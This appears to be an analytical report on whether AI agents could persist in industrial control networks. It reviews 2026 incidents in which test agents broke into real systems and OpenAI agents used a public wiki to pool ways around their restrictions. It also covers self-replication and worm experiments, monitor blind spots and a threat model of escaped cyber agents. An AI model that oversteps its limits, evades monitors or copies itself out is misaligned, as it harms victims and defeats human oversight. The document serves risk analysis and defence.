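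None of the agents is known to have tried to stay in a network it entered. Anthropic found no attempts to conceal evidence, evade oversight or coordinate with other agents, and in the three incidents it reported in July, no model had copied itself out of the test environment. Every model kept to its exercise, and some tried to stop the task. An agent whose goal is to finish a test would be expected to behave this way, because it has no use for the victim's network afterwards. An agent with a months-long goal would have a reason to keep its access, and these incidents provide little evidence of how it would behave.

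In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because the models had false information about their surroundings. In September it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. Its researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from various points in the incident with stronger signs that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model may have stopped by luck, since it continued the attack in most of its re-runs.

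In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about applying this result to the real world because the models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated.

For industrial systems, an agent that mistakes a real plant for a test may be a more immediate danger than one with a hostile plan. Researchers now test models on industrial equipment, as Booz Allen did. If a test system were connected to a working plant without anyone noticing, a model could dismiss the signs that the plant was real and operate its pumps to complete the exercise.

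AISI had a similar problem in the same month. Its *Incident Report* describes agents that took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber test. Willison (2026), a software developer's blog post, quotes the technical details. AISI recorded 19 instances across 122 attempts at two exercises between 25 and 28 July. All 19 failed, and AISI knows of no harm. AISI identified the incident itself and made it public on 4 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) names the model as Mythos 5 and notes that AISI had deliberately given it internet access.

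Anthropic's first search found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. AISI found a much higher rate, 19 instances in 122 attempts, but it counted failed attempts, and all its agents had internet access. Many of the runs Anthropic searched may never have reached the internet. Anthropic's low rate could therefore mainly reflect a lack of opportunity, so it does not measure how likely a model with an open connection is to overstep.

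Less is public about the other companies' incidents. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from Google and Meta also reached real systems during security tests over the summer, and that most of the incidents across the four companies involved only basic methods. Google said in September that its Gemini model had breached three companies. These cases show that the problem extends beyond one developer. Martin gives no dates of entry or discovery for the Google and Meta cases, so we can't tell from them how long an agent can go unnoticed.

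Hugging Face may have noticed the intrusion by OpenAI's models. Anthropic implies this when it lists its own victims' failure to detect anything among the differences between its incidents and OpenAI's. OpenAI's models also had to defeat the isolation of their test environment, whereas Claude's connection was already open. The OpenAI incident is therefore more worrying for anyone who relies on a barrier to contain an agent. Anthropic's summary mentions no attempt by OpenAI's models to remain at Hugging Face.

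### Eighteen thousand posts on a German wiki

In early September 2026, researchers from a group called Collusion announced that they had found 18,000 posts by AI agents on an obscure German wiki. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's. According to Machine's *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a wiki. Humans attacked the power grid* (2026), their task was timed web research, and they were supposed to have read-only access to the internet. They used the wiki to exchange answers, pool their research and share ways around their restrictions.

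OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its agents had written to several internet sites, and said standards for when and how to disclose such incidents were overdue. Outsiders were the first to make this incident public. The posts had dropped off abruptly before then, which led to speculation that OpenAI had already found and closed the channel. Machine does not report how long the agents had been posting.

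The posts are relevant to persistence because the agents left them on a public wiki, where they stay up after the agent that wrote them has stopped and other agents can read them. The record of an agent's earlier steps is normally kept by its developer, who can delete it. The information lasted in this case, but there is no sign that any agent tried to keep itself running. The researchers could not see the agents' reasoning, so it is unclear whether any of them intended the posts to outlast the task.

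Machine compares the episode with two acts of physical sabotage in Germany around the same time. An attack on a substation near Cologne disconnected five generating units with a combined capacity of 4,200 megawatts, though the wider electricity supply stayed stable. No AI agent is publicly known to have had a comparable effect on a power grid.

### How close these agents came to being rogue

| Agents | When they acted | Time until discovery | Who noticed | Did they try to remain? |
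|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | 6 to 8 months | Anthropic, on a later search | No sign of it |
| Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and a research model | April 2026 at the earliest | Up to about 3.5 months | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | No sign of it |
| OpenAI's models at Hugging Face | Disclosed 21 July 2026 | Not established | Possibly Hugging Face | None reported |
| Mythos 5 in AISI's test | 25 to 28 July 2026 | About 10 days at most | AISI | Never got in |
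| Google's and Meta's models | Reported by September 2026 | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| OpenAI's agents on the wiki | Before September 2026 | Not established | Outside researchers, possibly OpenAI earlier | Left posts, but no sign of trying to keep running |

Several of these agents met part of the definition of a rogue agent, since they kept working towards results their developers would have forbidden. It is less clear whether they were outside anyone's control. Anthropic's models ran on the company's own dedicated machines, and it could have stopped them at any moment if it had known what they were doing. A developer can start monitoring its agents much more easily than it can stop one running on computers it can't reach.

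Anthropic also had a complete record of each run, including the model's written reasoning, which it could search for incidents months later. A water utility that an agent had entered would have only its own logs, which may be sparse. If the agent ran on a stolen copy of a model, the developer would have no record either. The published cases come almost entirely from places where somebody was recording the agent, so the absence of cases from control networks is weaker evidence that none have occurred than it would be if those networks kept good records.

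Monitors can miss an incident even when they have full records of it. Anthropic tested whether its monitoring would have caught the incidents, and its new live monitors, which can block an action, caught this behaviour reliably. Another kind of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model kept describing its surroundings as simulated.

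### Dragos's assessment and the NCSC's forecast

In May 2026, Dragos wrote that it was not observing attackers with autonomous AI capable of compromising and disrupting infrastructure. It also judged that current models gave attackers no new OT-specific capabilities, though they made OT easier to find. In November, however, Britain's NCSC considered it "highly likely" that attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). In British government assessments, "highly likely" means a probability of about 80% to 90%.

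Dragos bases its view on intrusions it has investigated, such as the one in Monterrey. This is direct evidence, and since Dragos sells protection against such attacks, it had little commercial reason to play them down. But Dragos can only describe intrusions that someone discovered and that it learned about. Its assessment is also seven months old, and models have since done much better in laboratory tests on industrial systems.

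The NCSC's evidence is broader but harder to check. *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* says the agency's assessments combine classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic work and open sources. Outsiders can't examine the classified part. In public, officials point to the number of software flaws that companies are finding and fixing. The maintainers of Linux, the operating system on many servers and industrial devices, fixed more than a thousand in one month. Martin notes that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in attacks, and he had reported the same in September.

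The delay may be because finding a flaw is only the first step of an attack. Defenders may also be fixing flaws fast enough to cancel out the attackers' gains. That would be less reassuring for OT, where updates take much longer to install. When the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, gave an earlier version of the forecast in June, his concern was known weaknesses in old infrastructure technology, according to ITPro's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks*.

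The two assessments are compatible because they concern different events. Dragos was describing autonomous attacks on control systems up to the spring of 2026. The NCSC was forecasting ransomware that uses AI in some way, against any critical infrastructure organisation, over the next two years. Ransomware that locked a water company's billing computers would fulfil the forecast even if the pumps were unaffected. O'Sullivan (2026), in *National Cyber Security Centre warns of AI-powered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure*, reports that the NCSC thinks attackers will mostly use AI to make familiar methods faster and more widespread, rather than to run whole attacks autonomously. Dragos drew much the same conclusion from Monterrey.

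*NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) gives figures that fit this view. In the NCSC's review, 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts. Cheaper and faster versions of these attacks would be enough to make the forecast come true.

Both assessments forecast how criminals and hostile states will use AI in attacks, so we can't derive from them the probability that an agent will enter a control network on its own account. The NCSC's language has become stronger since November. *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, which it published in early December, describes the progress of the most advanced models as changing the risks for all organisations. Better models would also make a rogue agent more capable, whether or not they made one more likely to arise.

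## What would an agent need in order to keep running there?

A resident agent, whose model runs inside the control network, needs a computer with at least several gigabytes of free memory, far more than any PLC has. A remote agent, whose model runs elsewhere, needs almost nothing inside the network, but it can no longer act there once somebody cuts its link, closes its account or switches off the computers it runs on.

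### How much memory a model takes up

Each number in a model's weights is a parameter, and the memory that the weights take up is

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers often store each of a model's parameters in 16 bits. Rounding the parameters to 4 bits shrinks the file to a quarter of the size and usually makes the model somewhat less capable. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters needs 4 GB, one with 100 billion needs 50 GB, and one with a trillion needs 500 GB.

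Published figures match the formula. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can break into a server and set up a working copy of a model there. The largest model copied has 122 billion parameters and takes up about 119 GB, or roughly 8 bits per parameter. At 4 bits per parameter, it would need 61 GB.

These are minimum figures. The model also needs working memory for the text it is processing, and an agent's record of its earlier steps can make that text very long.

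### How much memory control equipment has

Manufacturers' data sheets show how far PLCs fall short of the memory an agent would need. Siemens' *6ES7214-1AG40-0XB0*, the product page for a common small PLC, lists 150 KB for program and data combined. A newer small model has 1 MB, according to Siemens (2025). Among large PLCs, Rockwell Automation's *ControlLogix 5580 Controllers* lists up to 40 MB, and Siemens' *6ES7518-3AT10-0AB0* lists 12 MB for the program and 150 MB for data.

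Control-room computers have far more memory. *Hardware requirements*, part of the manual for the SCADA product WinCC OA, recommends 8 GB for an operator's computer, 32 GB for a small server and 64 GB for a server that runs a large plant. Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories' *SEL-3355 Computing Platform* describes a rugged substation computer with 4 to 64 GB.

Turning the formula round gives the largest 4-bit model that each machine could hold if it held nothing else:

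| Machine | Memory | Largest model, in parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Small PLC | 150 KB | 300,000 |
| Newer small PLC | 1 MB | 2 million |
| Large PLC (Rockwell) | Up to 40 MB | 80 million |
| Large PLC (Siemens) | 162 MB | 324 million |
| Operator's computer | 8 GB | 16 billion |
| Small SCADA server | 32 GB | 64 billion |
| Large SCADA server | 64 GB | 128 billion |
| Substation computer | 4 to 64 GB | 8 to 128 billion |

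These limits overstate what an agent could use, because every one of these machines already needs some of its capacity for its existing work. Even with its full capacity, no PLC could run a capable agent. A model with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, needs about 25 times the memory of the largest PLC in the table and about 27,000 times that of the smallest.

A trillion-parameter model would not fit in most control rooms either, because it would fill the memory of eight large SCADA servers. A 100-billion-parameter model would in theory fit in one such server, but it would leave 14 GB for software that is supposed to have 64 GB. Older machines have even less memory. The recommended amounts for an earlier version of WinCC OA were 4, 8 and 32 GB for the same three roles. OT equipment stays in service so long that many plants probably still have computers with about that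 much memory.

On newer servers, memory alone doesn't rule out models with up to a few tens of billions of parameters. In Air and colleagues' tests, a model in this range, with 27 billion parameters, broke into an easy target and set up a working copy of itself in 16 of the 48 runs in which it did not refuse. A plant may also keep the same servers for a decade while the models that fit on them improve. One 35-billion-parameter model failed in all 25 of its runs, while its successor, which is the same size, succeeded in 4 of 31.

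An agent could run a strong model without stealing any weights, because anyone can download open-weight models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts the best of these only four to seven months behind the best closed models. But leading open-weight models tend to have hundreds of billions of parameters, so an agent confined to a control-room server would have to use a weaker one.

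The agent would also be slow. Air and colleagues ran their models on data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units). WinCC OA's recommendations don't include a GPU, and specify only a screen resolution under graphics. To produce each word or part of a word, a computer has to read much of the model from memory. A data-centre GPU with 80 GB can read about 2,000 GB a second, and an ordinary server perhaps 50. At a fortieth of the speed, a decision that takes 30 seconds on the GPU would take 20 minutes. Many industrial processes change slowly enough that this delay would matter little, so slowness alone would not make a resident agent harmless.

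### What a defender could notice

A resident agent would leave three fairly crude signs: a large transfer when the model arrives, gigabytes of unexplained memory use, and high processor load whenever the model runs. Stuxnet was only about half a megabyte, so it left none of these signs.

WinCC OA requires a connection of at least 100 megabits per second between servers and operators' computers. At that speed, a 4 GB model takes more than five minutes to transfer, a 50 GB model more than an hour, and a 500 GB model about eleven hours. The faster connections recommended for servers would cut these times to a tenth.

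The volume of data in a model transfer would stand out more than the transfer's duration. A SCADA server that reads 1,000 four-byte values every five seconds would collect about 69 MB a day, so a 50 GB model is as much data as about two years of readings. Real traffic is several times larger because each message carries addresses and other overhead, but the model would still equal months of traffic.

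Air and colleagues list similar signs, including large transfers, unusual GPU use and unfamiliar programs. They warn that defenders may miss these signs because companies that work with AI often move large models around. Unusual transfers should be easier to spot at a water works, where the largest routine transfers are probably backups and staff should know when those run and where they go.

Extra load could also disturb the plant's own software. The WinCC OA documentation warns that on one small industrial computer the software supports, even a virus scanner can cause a high load during an update. An operator whose screen starts to freeze will call someone, though that person may well blame the SCADA software.

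None of this helps if nobody is looking for the agent. In tests by Air and colleagues, each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to set up, while the median time they cite for companies to detect an intruder is ten days.

### The University of Toronto's worm

Many machines can share one model to get around the shortage of memory. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a worm that does this. A worm is malware that copies itself from machine to machine. Earlier worms carried a fixed set of attacks, but this one, developed mainly at the University of Toronto, used an open-weight model to work out an attack for each machine it met.

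The model needed a GPU with 80 GB of memory. The test network had 33 virtual machines, five of which represented computers with such a GPU. The other 28 could run only the lighter part of the program, which sent prompts to a model running elsewhere and acted on the responses.

The researchers ran the worm 15 times for seven days each. On average, it gained full control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. Most attempts to break in failed, but other copies kept trying. The worm took about five days to reach half the network because each target required hundreds of requests to the model. By comparison, WannaCry, a conventional worm, spread around the world within days in 2017.

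The claim that the worm can run on stolen computing power rests on two experiments. In the main runs, a pool of the researchers' own GPUs handled all the requests, which let them test several networks at once with limited hardware. In a separate test, the worm installed its model on a captured machine with a GPU in 22 of 32 attempts. Both experiments worked, but the main runs don't show that a worm can run on stolen computing power for a week.

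The test network was also very unlike a control network. Every machine could reach every other and had at least one known weakness, and none had security software. One virtual machine imitated an industrial sensor, but there were no PLCs and no physical process. Guan and colleagues call this a worst case and expect even basic segmentation to limit the worm substantially.

They also left out features that would have helped the worm hide or resist removal, so the study measures how far it spread, not how long it could have persisted. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a review of threats from AI agents, likewise describes the experiment as stronger evidence for adaptation than for covert operation.

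Guan and colleagues argue that the worm has no single point of failure, because when defenders clean some machines, the surviving copies keep running and can reinfect those machines. This holds only while the copies can reach a machine with a suitable GPU. Guan and colleagues estimate that manufacturers shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs in four years, but few of those will be at industrial sites such as pump houses. In a control network without a suitable GPU, every copy would depend on a model running outside the network, and defenders could disable all the copies by cutting the connection.

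### An agent that runs elsewhere

A remote agent avoids the memory problem. Inside the network it needs only a working account, or a small program like the IOCONTROL back door. Most of its traffic would be short commands and their results, and a whole attack would probably involve less data than one phone photo. The main sign of the agent is a connection to somewhere the plant has no reason to contact, since a defender can't count on a bulk transfer or an overloaded server to reveal it.

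Somebody has to provide the computing outside the network. Air and colleagues estimate that renting a GPU that can run the 27-billion-parameter model costs $1 to $2 an hour, and that renting the two GPUs needed for the 122-billion-parameter model costs $5 to $8 an hour in total. A year of continuous use would cost roughly $9,000 to $18,000 for the smaller model and $44,000 to $70,000 for the larger.

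An agent that pays by use and is mostly idle would need much less. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. With two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, it cost an estimated $46 and $1.19. These costs would not stop a criminal, but they are a bigger obstacle for a rogue agent, which has no money of its own and would have to obtain some or use someone else's computers.

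Whoever provides the agent's computing can take it away. If the agent uses a developer's service, the developer can monitor it and ban its account. AISI points out that developers lose this control once they publish a model's weights, because people can run copies on private systems. If those copies run on rented machines, the cloud company can still close the account, and the owner of a hijacked server can wipe it.

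A remote agent can persist only while the utility leaves the link open and the account valid, and the provider keeps the model running. A resident agent, which runs inside the plant's own network, needs none of these, but it does need hardware that most plants don't have.

### Restarts, outages and changed passwords

A restart clears a computer's memory, so something would have to start the agent again automatically, and the agent would have to reload its weights and notes from disk. Investigators could also look for whatever starts it. A PLC has almost no room for such notes. Siemens (2021) lists at most 10 KB of working data that survive a loss of power on one small model, enough for a few pages of text.

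The same restart would barely affect a remote agent, because its model and notes are stored elsewhere. It would lose its connection and, if its account still worked, log in again.

Power cuts are less likely to interrupt control-room machines that have backup power, which WinCC OA recommends for servers. Planned outages are a greater threat to an agent, because staff may switch machines off for days, install updates and compare the controllers' programs with approved copies. While a machine is off, an agent installed on it can't run, and an agent running elsewhere can't use it to reach other equipment. Either agent might resume afterwards if staff left its files and accounts unchanged.

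When a utility replaces a server, a resident agent on the old one is lost unless there is another copy. Replacement is rare. If a server lasts 12 years, the chance that it is replaced in any given year is about 8%. A remote agent that relied on the old server would also lose access, but it might be able to log in to the new one if it had a stolen password. A new modem or firewall could be a greater threat to a remote agent, and the utility might install one without knowing that anyone was using the old one.

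A utility may not change its passwords, but if it does, the change threatens a remote agent more than a resident one. A resident agent can keep running on its own machine, though it may lose access to others. A remote agent with a single account may lose all its access at once, unless it keeps stealing current passwords as Volt Typhoon did.

### The argument for a catastrophe

Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that a military AI cyber agent, which they define as a fully autonomous AI agent that plans and carries out cyber operations, could make itself almost impossible to remove. They don't claim that anyone has deployed one or that a catastrophe is likely. They define catastrophic risks as events of low or unknown probability that would cause enormous losses.

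They argue that AI tools can already carry out nearly every stage of a cyberattack, so the remaining work is mainly to combine them into one agent. In their view, states will want to build such agents and use them against electricity, fuel and water, because the threat of disruption gives states power over an enemy. If an agent escaped control, it could copy itself to many networks, divide its model among many machines and keep spare copies of each part. It would then repair itself whenever defenders removed a few machines. Defenders could not be certain they had removed all of it, and it could keep attacking infrastructure.

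The claim that agents have the necessary abilities has become better supported since 2025. Dubber and Lazar thought the weakest part of this claim was an agent's ability to pursue its final objective without help. Models have since done this in AISI's simulated attacks and in *PLCBench*.

The claim about states' motives is plausible, and Volt Typhoon shows that at least one state-linked group wants to be able to disrupt infrastructure. But Volt Typhoon gains access through human operators and stolen passwords, and a government might hesitate to release a weapon it can't recall. Dubber and Lazar suggest that smaller states could want a "dead hand", an agent that retaliates even after the government has fallen. Ordinary malware could do the same job if it were set to activate when someone stops resetting a timer, so this is a weaker reason to build an AI agent than it seems.

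Experiments from 2026 partly support the idea that an agent could copy itself to new machines. In one of Air and colleagues' tests, a model copied itself through a chain of four rented machines on three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes, after a single instruction. The researchers had supplied the targets, each with a suitable GPU and an easily exploited weakness. Air and colleagues think finding such servers on the real internet is probably the main obstacle. They tested only whether models can copy themselves when told to, so the results don't show whether models would do so unasked.

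The argument fits control networks worst when it relies on dividing the model among many machines. If each control-room computer could spare 8 GB, a 500 GB model would need 63 of them, or 126 with a spare copy of each part. Dividing it among PLCs with 40 MB each would take 12,500 of them, and they could no longer control equipment.

Distance between the machines adds delay. If the 63 machines are spread across the internet and each step from one to the next takes 50 milliseconds, the model needs more than three seconds to produce each token (a word or part of a word). A 500-token answer would take about 26 minutes.

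Dubber and Lazar acknowledge that delays and low bandwidth "impose real limits on responsiveness and stealth", but think these are engineering problems that a few years of work could solve. They may be right about the internet as a whole, which has plenty of machines with GPUs. But control networks are short of memory, and although better engineering can reduce how much a model needs, it can't add memory to a PLC.

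They also answer the objection that such large files would give an agent away. They reply that monitoring has gaps, and cite breaches in which hundreds of gigabytes left company networks without timely detection. Those companies handled large amounts of data every day, so the examples are weak evidence about a network that mostly carries sensor readings. Their other reply is that an agent needs full copies only where there is enough computing power, and can put small programs in other places. That is reasonable, but it means the water works would hold only a remote agent's foothold, which depends on the link to that agent, and not the model itself.

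The utility then only has to keep the agent out of its own network, which is a much smaller task than removing every copy from the internet, the task Dubber and Lazar describe. The agent could still come back by another route, but to cause a catastrophe it would have to disrupt many plants at once, each with its own equipment and ability to run by hand. Dubber and Lazar themselves recommend segmentation and manual controls, which would be pointless if such an agent were unstoppable.

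Their paper makes a better case that a widely copied agent could threaten infrastructure from outside than that it could live there.

### What would an agent gain?

A control network would be a poor place for an agent whose only goal was to keep running. Memory is scarce, unusual traffic is easy to notice, and engineers have good reason to investigate a machine that slows down. Ordinary data centres have far more computing power. Such an agent would also have some reason not to damage the grid, since the computers it runs on need electricity, although a blackout in one region would not affect copies in another.

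A control network does provide power over physical equipment. That could be useful to an agent that wanted to threaten people, or to one that someone built to attack infrastructure and then lost control of. Such an agent can run elsewhere as long as it has access to the equipment, so the network's limited memory does little to protect the plant.

The hardware limits could also weaken if utilities buy GPU servers to run their own AI, such as camera image analysis or a maintenance assistant, and connect them to the control network. Large model files and busy processors would then be normal in the plant.

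## Could the agent be one that the operator installed?

Yes, and an installed agent is the kind best placed to last in a control network, because the utility itself gives it an account, a computer and a reason to be there. The harm it could do depends on its permissions. In the published cases, language-model agents in grid control rooms only advise people, and the AI that operates equipment directly is much narrower.

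### An agent with its own login

When the operator installs the agent, staff handle most of what an intruder would have to arrange. They make sure the agent starts again after a server restart, give it the new password when its password changes, and replace the server when it wears out. The shortage of memory in control rooms also matters less, because a utility that wants an AI assistant will buy a machine that can run it. Khuhro, in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, reports that EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, is exploring control-room applications that can run open-weight models on the utility's own premises where no outside connection is acceptable. Khuhro is an executive at OATI, which sells software to grid operators. Running the model on site helps keep operational data from leaking, but it also means that cutting the outside link would not stop the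 model.

An installed agent doesn't need to hide its presence. If it had a goal that its operator would forbid, it might still need to hide its actions, and the account it runs under would help it do so. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with CISA and other agencies, describes a fictional purchasing agent with overly broad access. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and approves payments through that tool. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every step, and they would look the same if the agent had approved the payments to pursue a forbidden goal.

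The agencies' other example is closer to persistence. An agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates to avoid reboots. It would then have removed two things that usually interrupt an agent's presence on a system, updates and reboots, without planning to persist.

### What companies have installed

The clearest case in a grid control room is at the California ISO, which coordinates the reliability of the grid in much of the western United States. Power companies there ask permission before they take a generator or a line out of service. Khuhro says the ISO receives more than 500 new generator requests and 200 transmission requests a day, which take analysts about 40 hours to review, or roughly three and a half minutes each. OATI's agents now check more than 500 of the next day's requests overnight in under eight minutes, answer questions about procedures and monitor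 critical outages. The agents only advise, and the reviewers see the evidence and make the final decision. An agent that overlooked a conflict between two outages could still do harm if a hurried reviewer trusted its report.

Other grid assistants follow the same pattern. Eurelectric's *Enline Agentic AI Grid Operator Assistant* describes a product that makes recommendations to operators, first in a trial run alongside them and then in an assisted pilot. In July, Emerson, whose control systems run power and water plants, announced agents that it says help operators resolve issues faster (Automation World, *Emerson Expands Ovation AI Portfolio with New Intelligent Agents*, 2026). Verdantix's *Market Insight* finds that utilities are adopting AI faster for forecasting and planning than for real-time autonomous control, which remains limited.

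Some industrial plants already let AI control equipment. At the Yokkaichi chemical plant in Japan, operators used to adjust two valves on a distillation column about every 15 minutes. In January 2022 the owner, now called ENEOS Materials, handed that job to an AI controller from the automation firm Yokogawa. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which Yokogawa sponsored, reports that the controller ran for 35 days without a manual takeover and has now been in use for more than four years, through regular shutdowns and maintenance. That is close to the length of Volt Typhoon's longest known intrusions, though the plant's owner installed this controller openly.

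The controller learned in a simulator of the plant by reinforcement learning (trial and error towards a score). Its goal can be badly chosen, but it only sets two valves, so it cannot explore a network or copy itself. Yokogawa (2025) has since installed several such controllers at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where they directly control the removal of acid gas. The company calls them "agents", but they have little in common with a language model that has a command line.

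Language models come closest to the controllers in engineering tools. Siemens advertises its Eigen Engineering Agent as AI "that acts, not just advises". The agent writes PLC programs and configures devices inside engineering software, and Siemens says more than 100 companies in 19 countries use it, including ANDRITZ Metals in Austria. Siemens' *Meet Eigen Engineering Agent* (2026) gives the same figures for a pilot, so they don't show how many running plants depend on the agent's code. The agent presents its results for human review, according to Blockport's *Siemens launches Eigen AI for automated PLC and HMI engineering*. A mistake reaches the machinery only after somebody loads the program onto a controller, but it may then stay there for years after the agent has finished.

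| Deployment | Task | Advises or acts |
|---|---|---|
| California ISO | Reviews planned outages | Advises |
| Enline's assistant | Recommends actions to grid operators | Advises |
| Yokkaichi chemical plant | Sets two valves | Acts |
| Fadhili gas plant | Controls acid gas removal | Acts |
| Siemens' engineering agent | Writes PLC programs, configures devices | Acts on the design, before people load it |

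These accounts come mostly from suppliers, who have little reason to publicise failures, and they don't show how common such systems are. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) reports a survey, sponsored by Nozomi and another security firm, in which 5.0% of respondents had AI agents in production for OT security and 16.2% were piloting them. The survey covers only security work, so it would not count a controller like the one at Yokkaichi. More worryingly, only 11.9% of respondents had formally mapped which AI decisions could affect physical processes, safety systems or continuity of operation.

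### AI that nobody decided to install

A utility can also acquire AI by replacing a broken device. Joint guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC warns that some OT equipment now comes with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work, so the replacement could add both a model and a new outside connection. The agencies advise operators to have suppliers state in the contract which AI features a product contains and where its models run, and to keep the ability to turn those features off. A large power company can probably insist on this, but a town's water department may have to accept the supplier's standard terms.

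Employees also bring in AI. An engineer might install an agent on a laptop to summarise logs, and if the same laptop connects to the SCADA system, the agent can use the engineer's access. *Ready or Not, AI Agents Are Here for OT*, an opinion piece in Manufacturing Business Technology, describes two hypothetical cases. In one, an agent tidying up a slow laptop deletes production records on a shared drive. In the other, an agent advises a technician to remove a software update that has broken her remote connection. She removes it, which restores the connection but reopens the security hole that the update had closed.

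Both scenarios are invented, but a real and much smaller incident in Australia resembles them. In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted a news report about an AI assistant that a customer had asked to book gym classes. Without being told to, the assistant reserved classes earlier than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, and it could not undo the removal.

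An agent on an engineer's laptop persists intermittently. It stops when the engineer closes the lid and starts again when they log in the next morning. A utility that has never approved an AI tool may not have the agent on any list of things to check.

### The agencies' guidance

CISA and ASD's ACSC published their guidance in December 2025 with other American agencies and partners in Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain. Its four principles are that operators should understand the risks of AI, decide whether a given use in OT is justified, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely.

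The agencies want operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop, because problems can escalate before anybody notices. They add that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They prefer that the plant push copies of its data out to the AI system, so that the AI has no standing access to the control network. They also want operators to be able to return every process that uses AI to ordinary automation or manual work, with thresholds for doing so set in advance.

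The advice on data is much better suited to an AI that advises than to one that acts. A model that receives a one-way copy of the historian's data can recommend a setting but can't apply it. To let the model act, the utility has to open a path back into the control network or run the model inside that network, and either choice removes some of the protection the one-way copy provided.

Rob Demain, who runs the security firm e2e-assure, thinks the agencies should have discouraged AI on anything connected to OT. SecurityBrief's *AI risks intensify cyber threats to critical infrastructure OT* (2025), which quotes him, describes the guidance as keeping AI away from control of OT systems altogether. The guidance itself is less strict. It mentions small predictive models running on PLCs and asks for caution with AI that influences control. Demain's rule would be simpler to enforce, but it would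 forbid the controller at Yokkaichi, which cut steam use by about 40% and works behind the plant's existing alarms and automatic shutdowns. His rule makes more sense for language-model agents, because their possible actions are far harder to list in advance. The agencies moved closer to his position in May, when they recommended in their guidance on agents that these be used only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

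Requiring a fallback is easier than keeping it working. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security*, cites a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which only 15% of respondents said they could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours. Losing an AI assistant is a milder problem if the ordinary automation still works. But at Yokkaichi, people must adjust the two valves by hand when the AI is off, and operators hired since 2022 may have had little practice. The agencies warn of this loss of skill.

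### From proposing a set point to applying it

Suppose a waterworks has a storage tank 5 metres deep that operators normally keep filled to 3.5 metres. The utility buys an AI assistant to save money by filling the tank when electricity is cheap. One evening before a hot weekend, the assistant underestimates demand and chooses a set point of 1 metre. The numbers are invented, but the early steps follow those at Yokkaichi, where for six months operators entered the AI's recommended settings by hand if they accepted them, before the AI could apply any itself.

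| Permission | How 1 metre would reach the pump | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Read a copy of the data | An operator types it in | The operator, by doing nothing |
| Write a set point after approval | An operator clicks "approve" | The operator, if the SCADA server enforces approval |
| Write a set point within limits | The assistant sends it | A limit in the PLC, here 2.5 to 4.5 metres |
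| Change the limits or the PLC's program | The assistant widens the limit, then sends it | Protection that the assistant can't alter, or an operator who notices |

The step to the second row is the largest change in permissions, because the assistant now has an account that can write to the plant. The step looks small to the operator, who now clicks to approve a change instead of typing it in. If only the assistant's own software asks for approval, a faulty or misaligned agent could make changes without asking. The SCADA server therefore has to reject any change that a person has not approved.

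In the third row, the PLC rejects 1 metre but would accept 2.5 metres, which might be too little water for a hot weekend with a large fire. Hard limits block absurd values but not plausible mistakes, which an assistant with a badly chosen goal would tend to make. If it were judged only by the electricity bill, it might keep the tank near the lower limit every evening. An operator could still notice the pattern and switch the assistant off.

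A rough calculation shows how much each check contributes. If the assistant makes *N* proposals a year, a share *h* of them is harmful, operators catch a share *c* of those, and the limits catch a share *l* of the rest, the number of harmful settings that reach the plant is

*N* × *h* × (1 − *c*) × (1 − *l*)

An agent that proposes a setting every 15 minutes makes about 35,000 proposals a year. If one in a thousand is harmful, operators catch 90% of those, and the limits catch 80% of the rest, about 0.7 harmful settings get through each year. Without the operators, about 7 would get through, and with neither check, about 35. These rates are made up, and the calculation assumes that the two checks are independent, which real checks are not, since a plausible value is likely to get past both.

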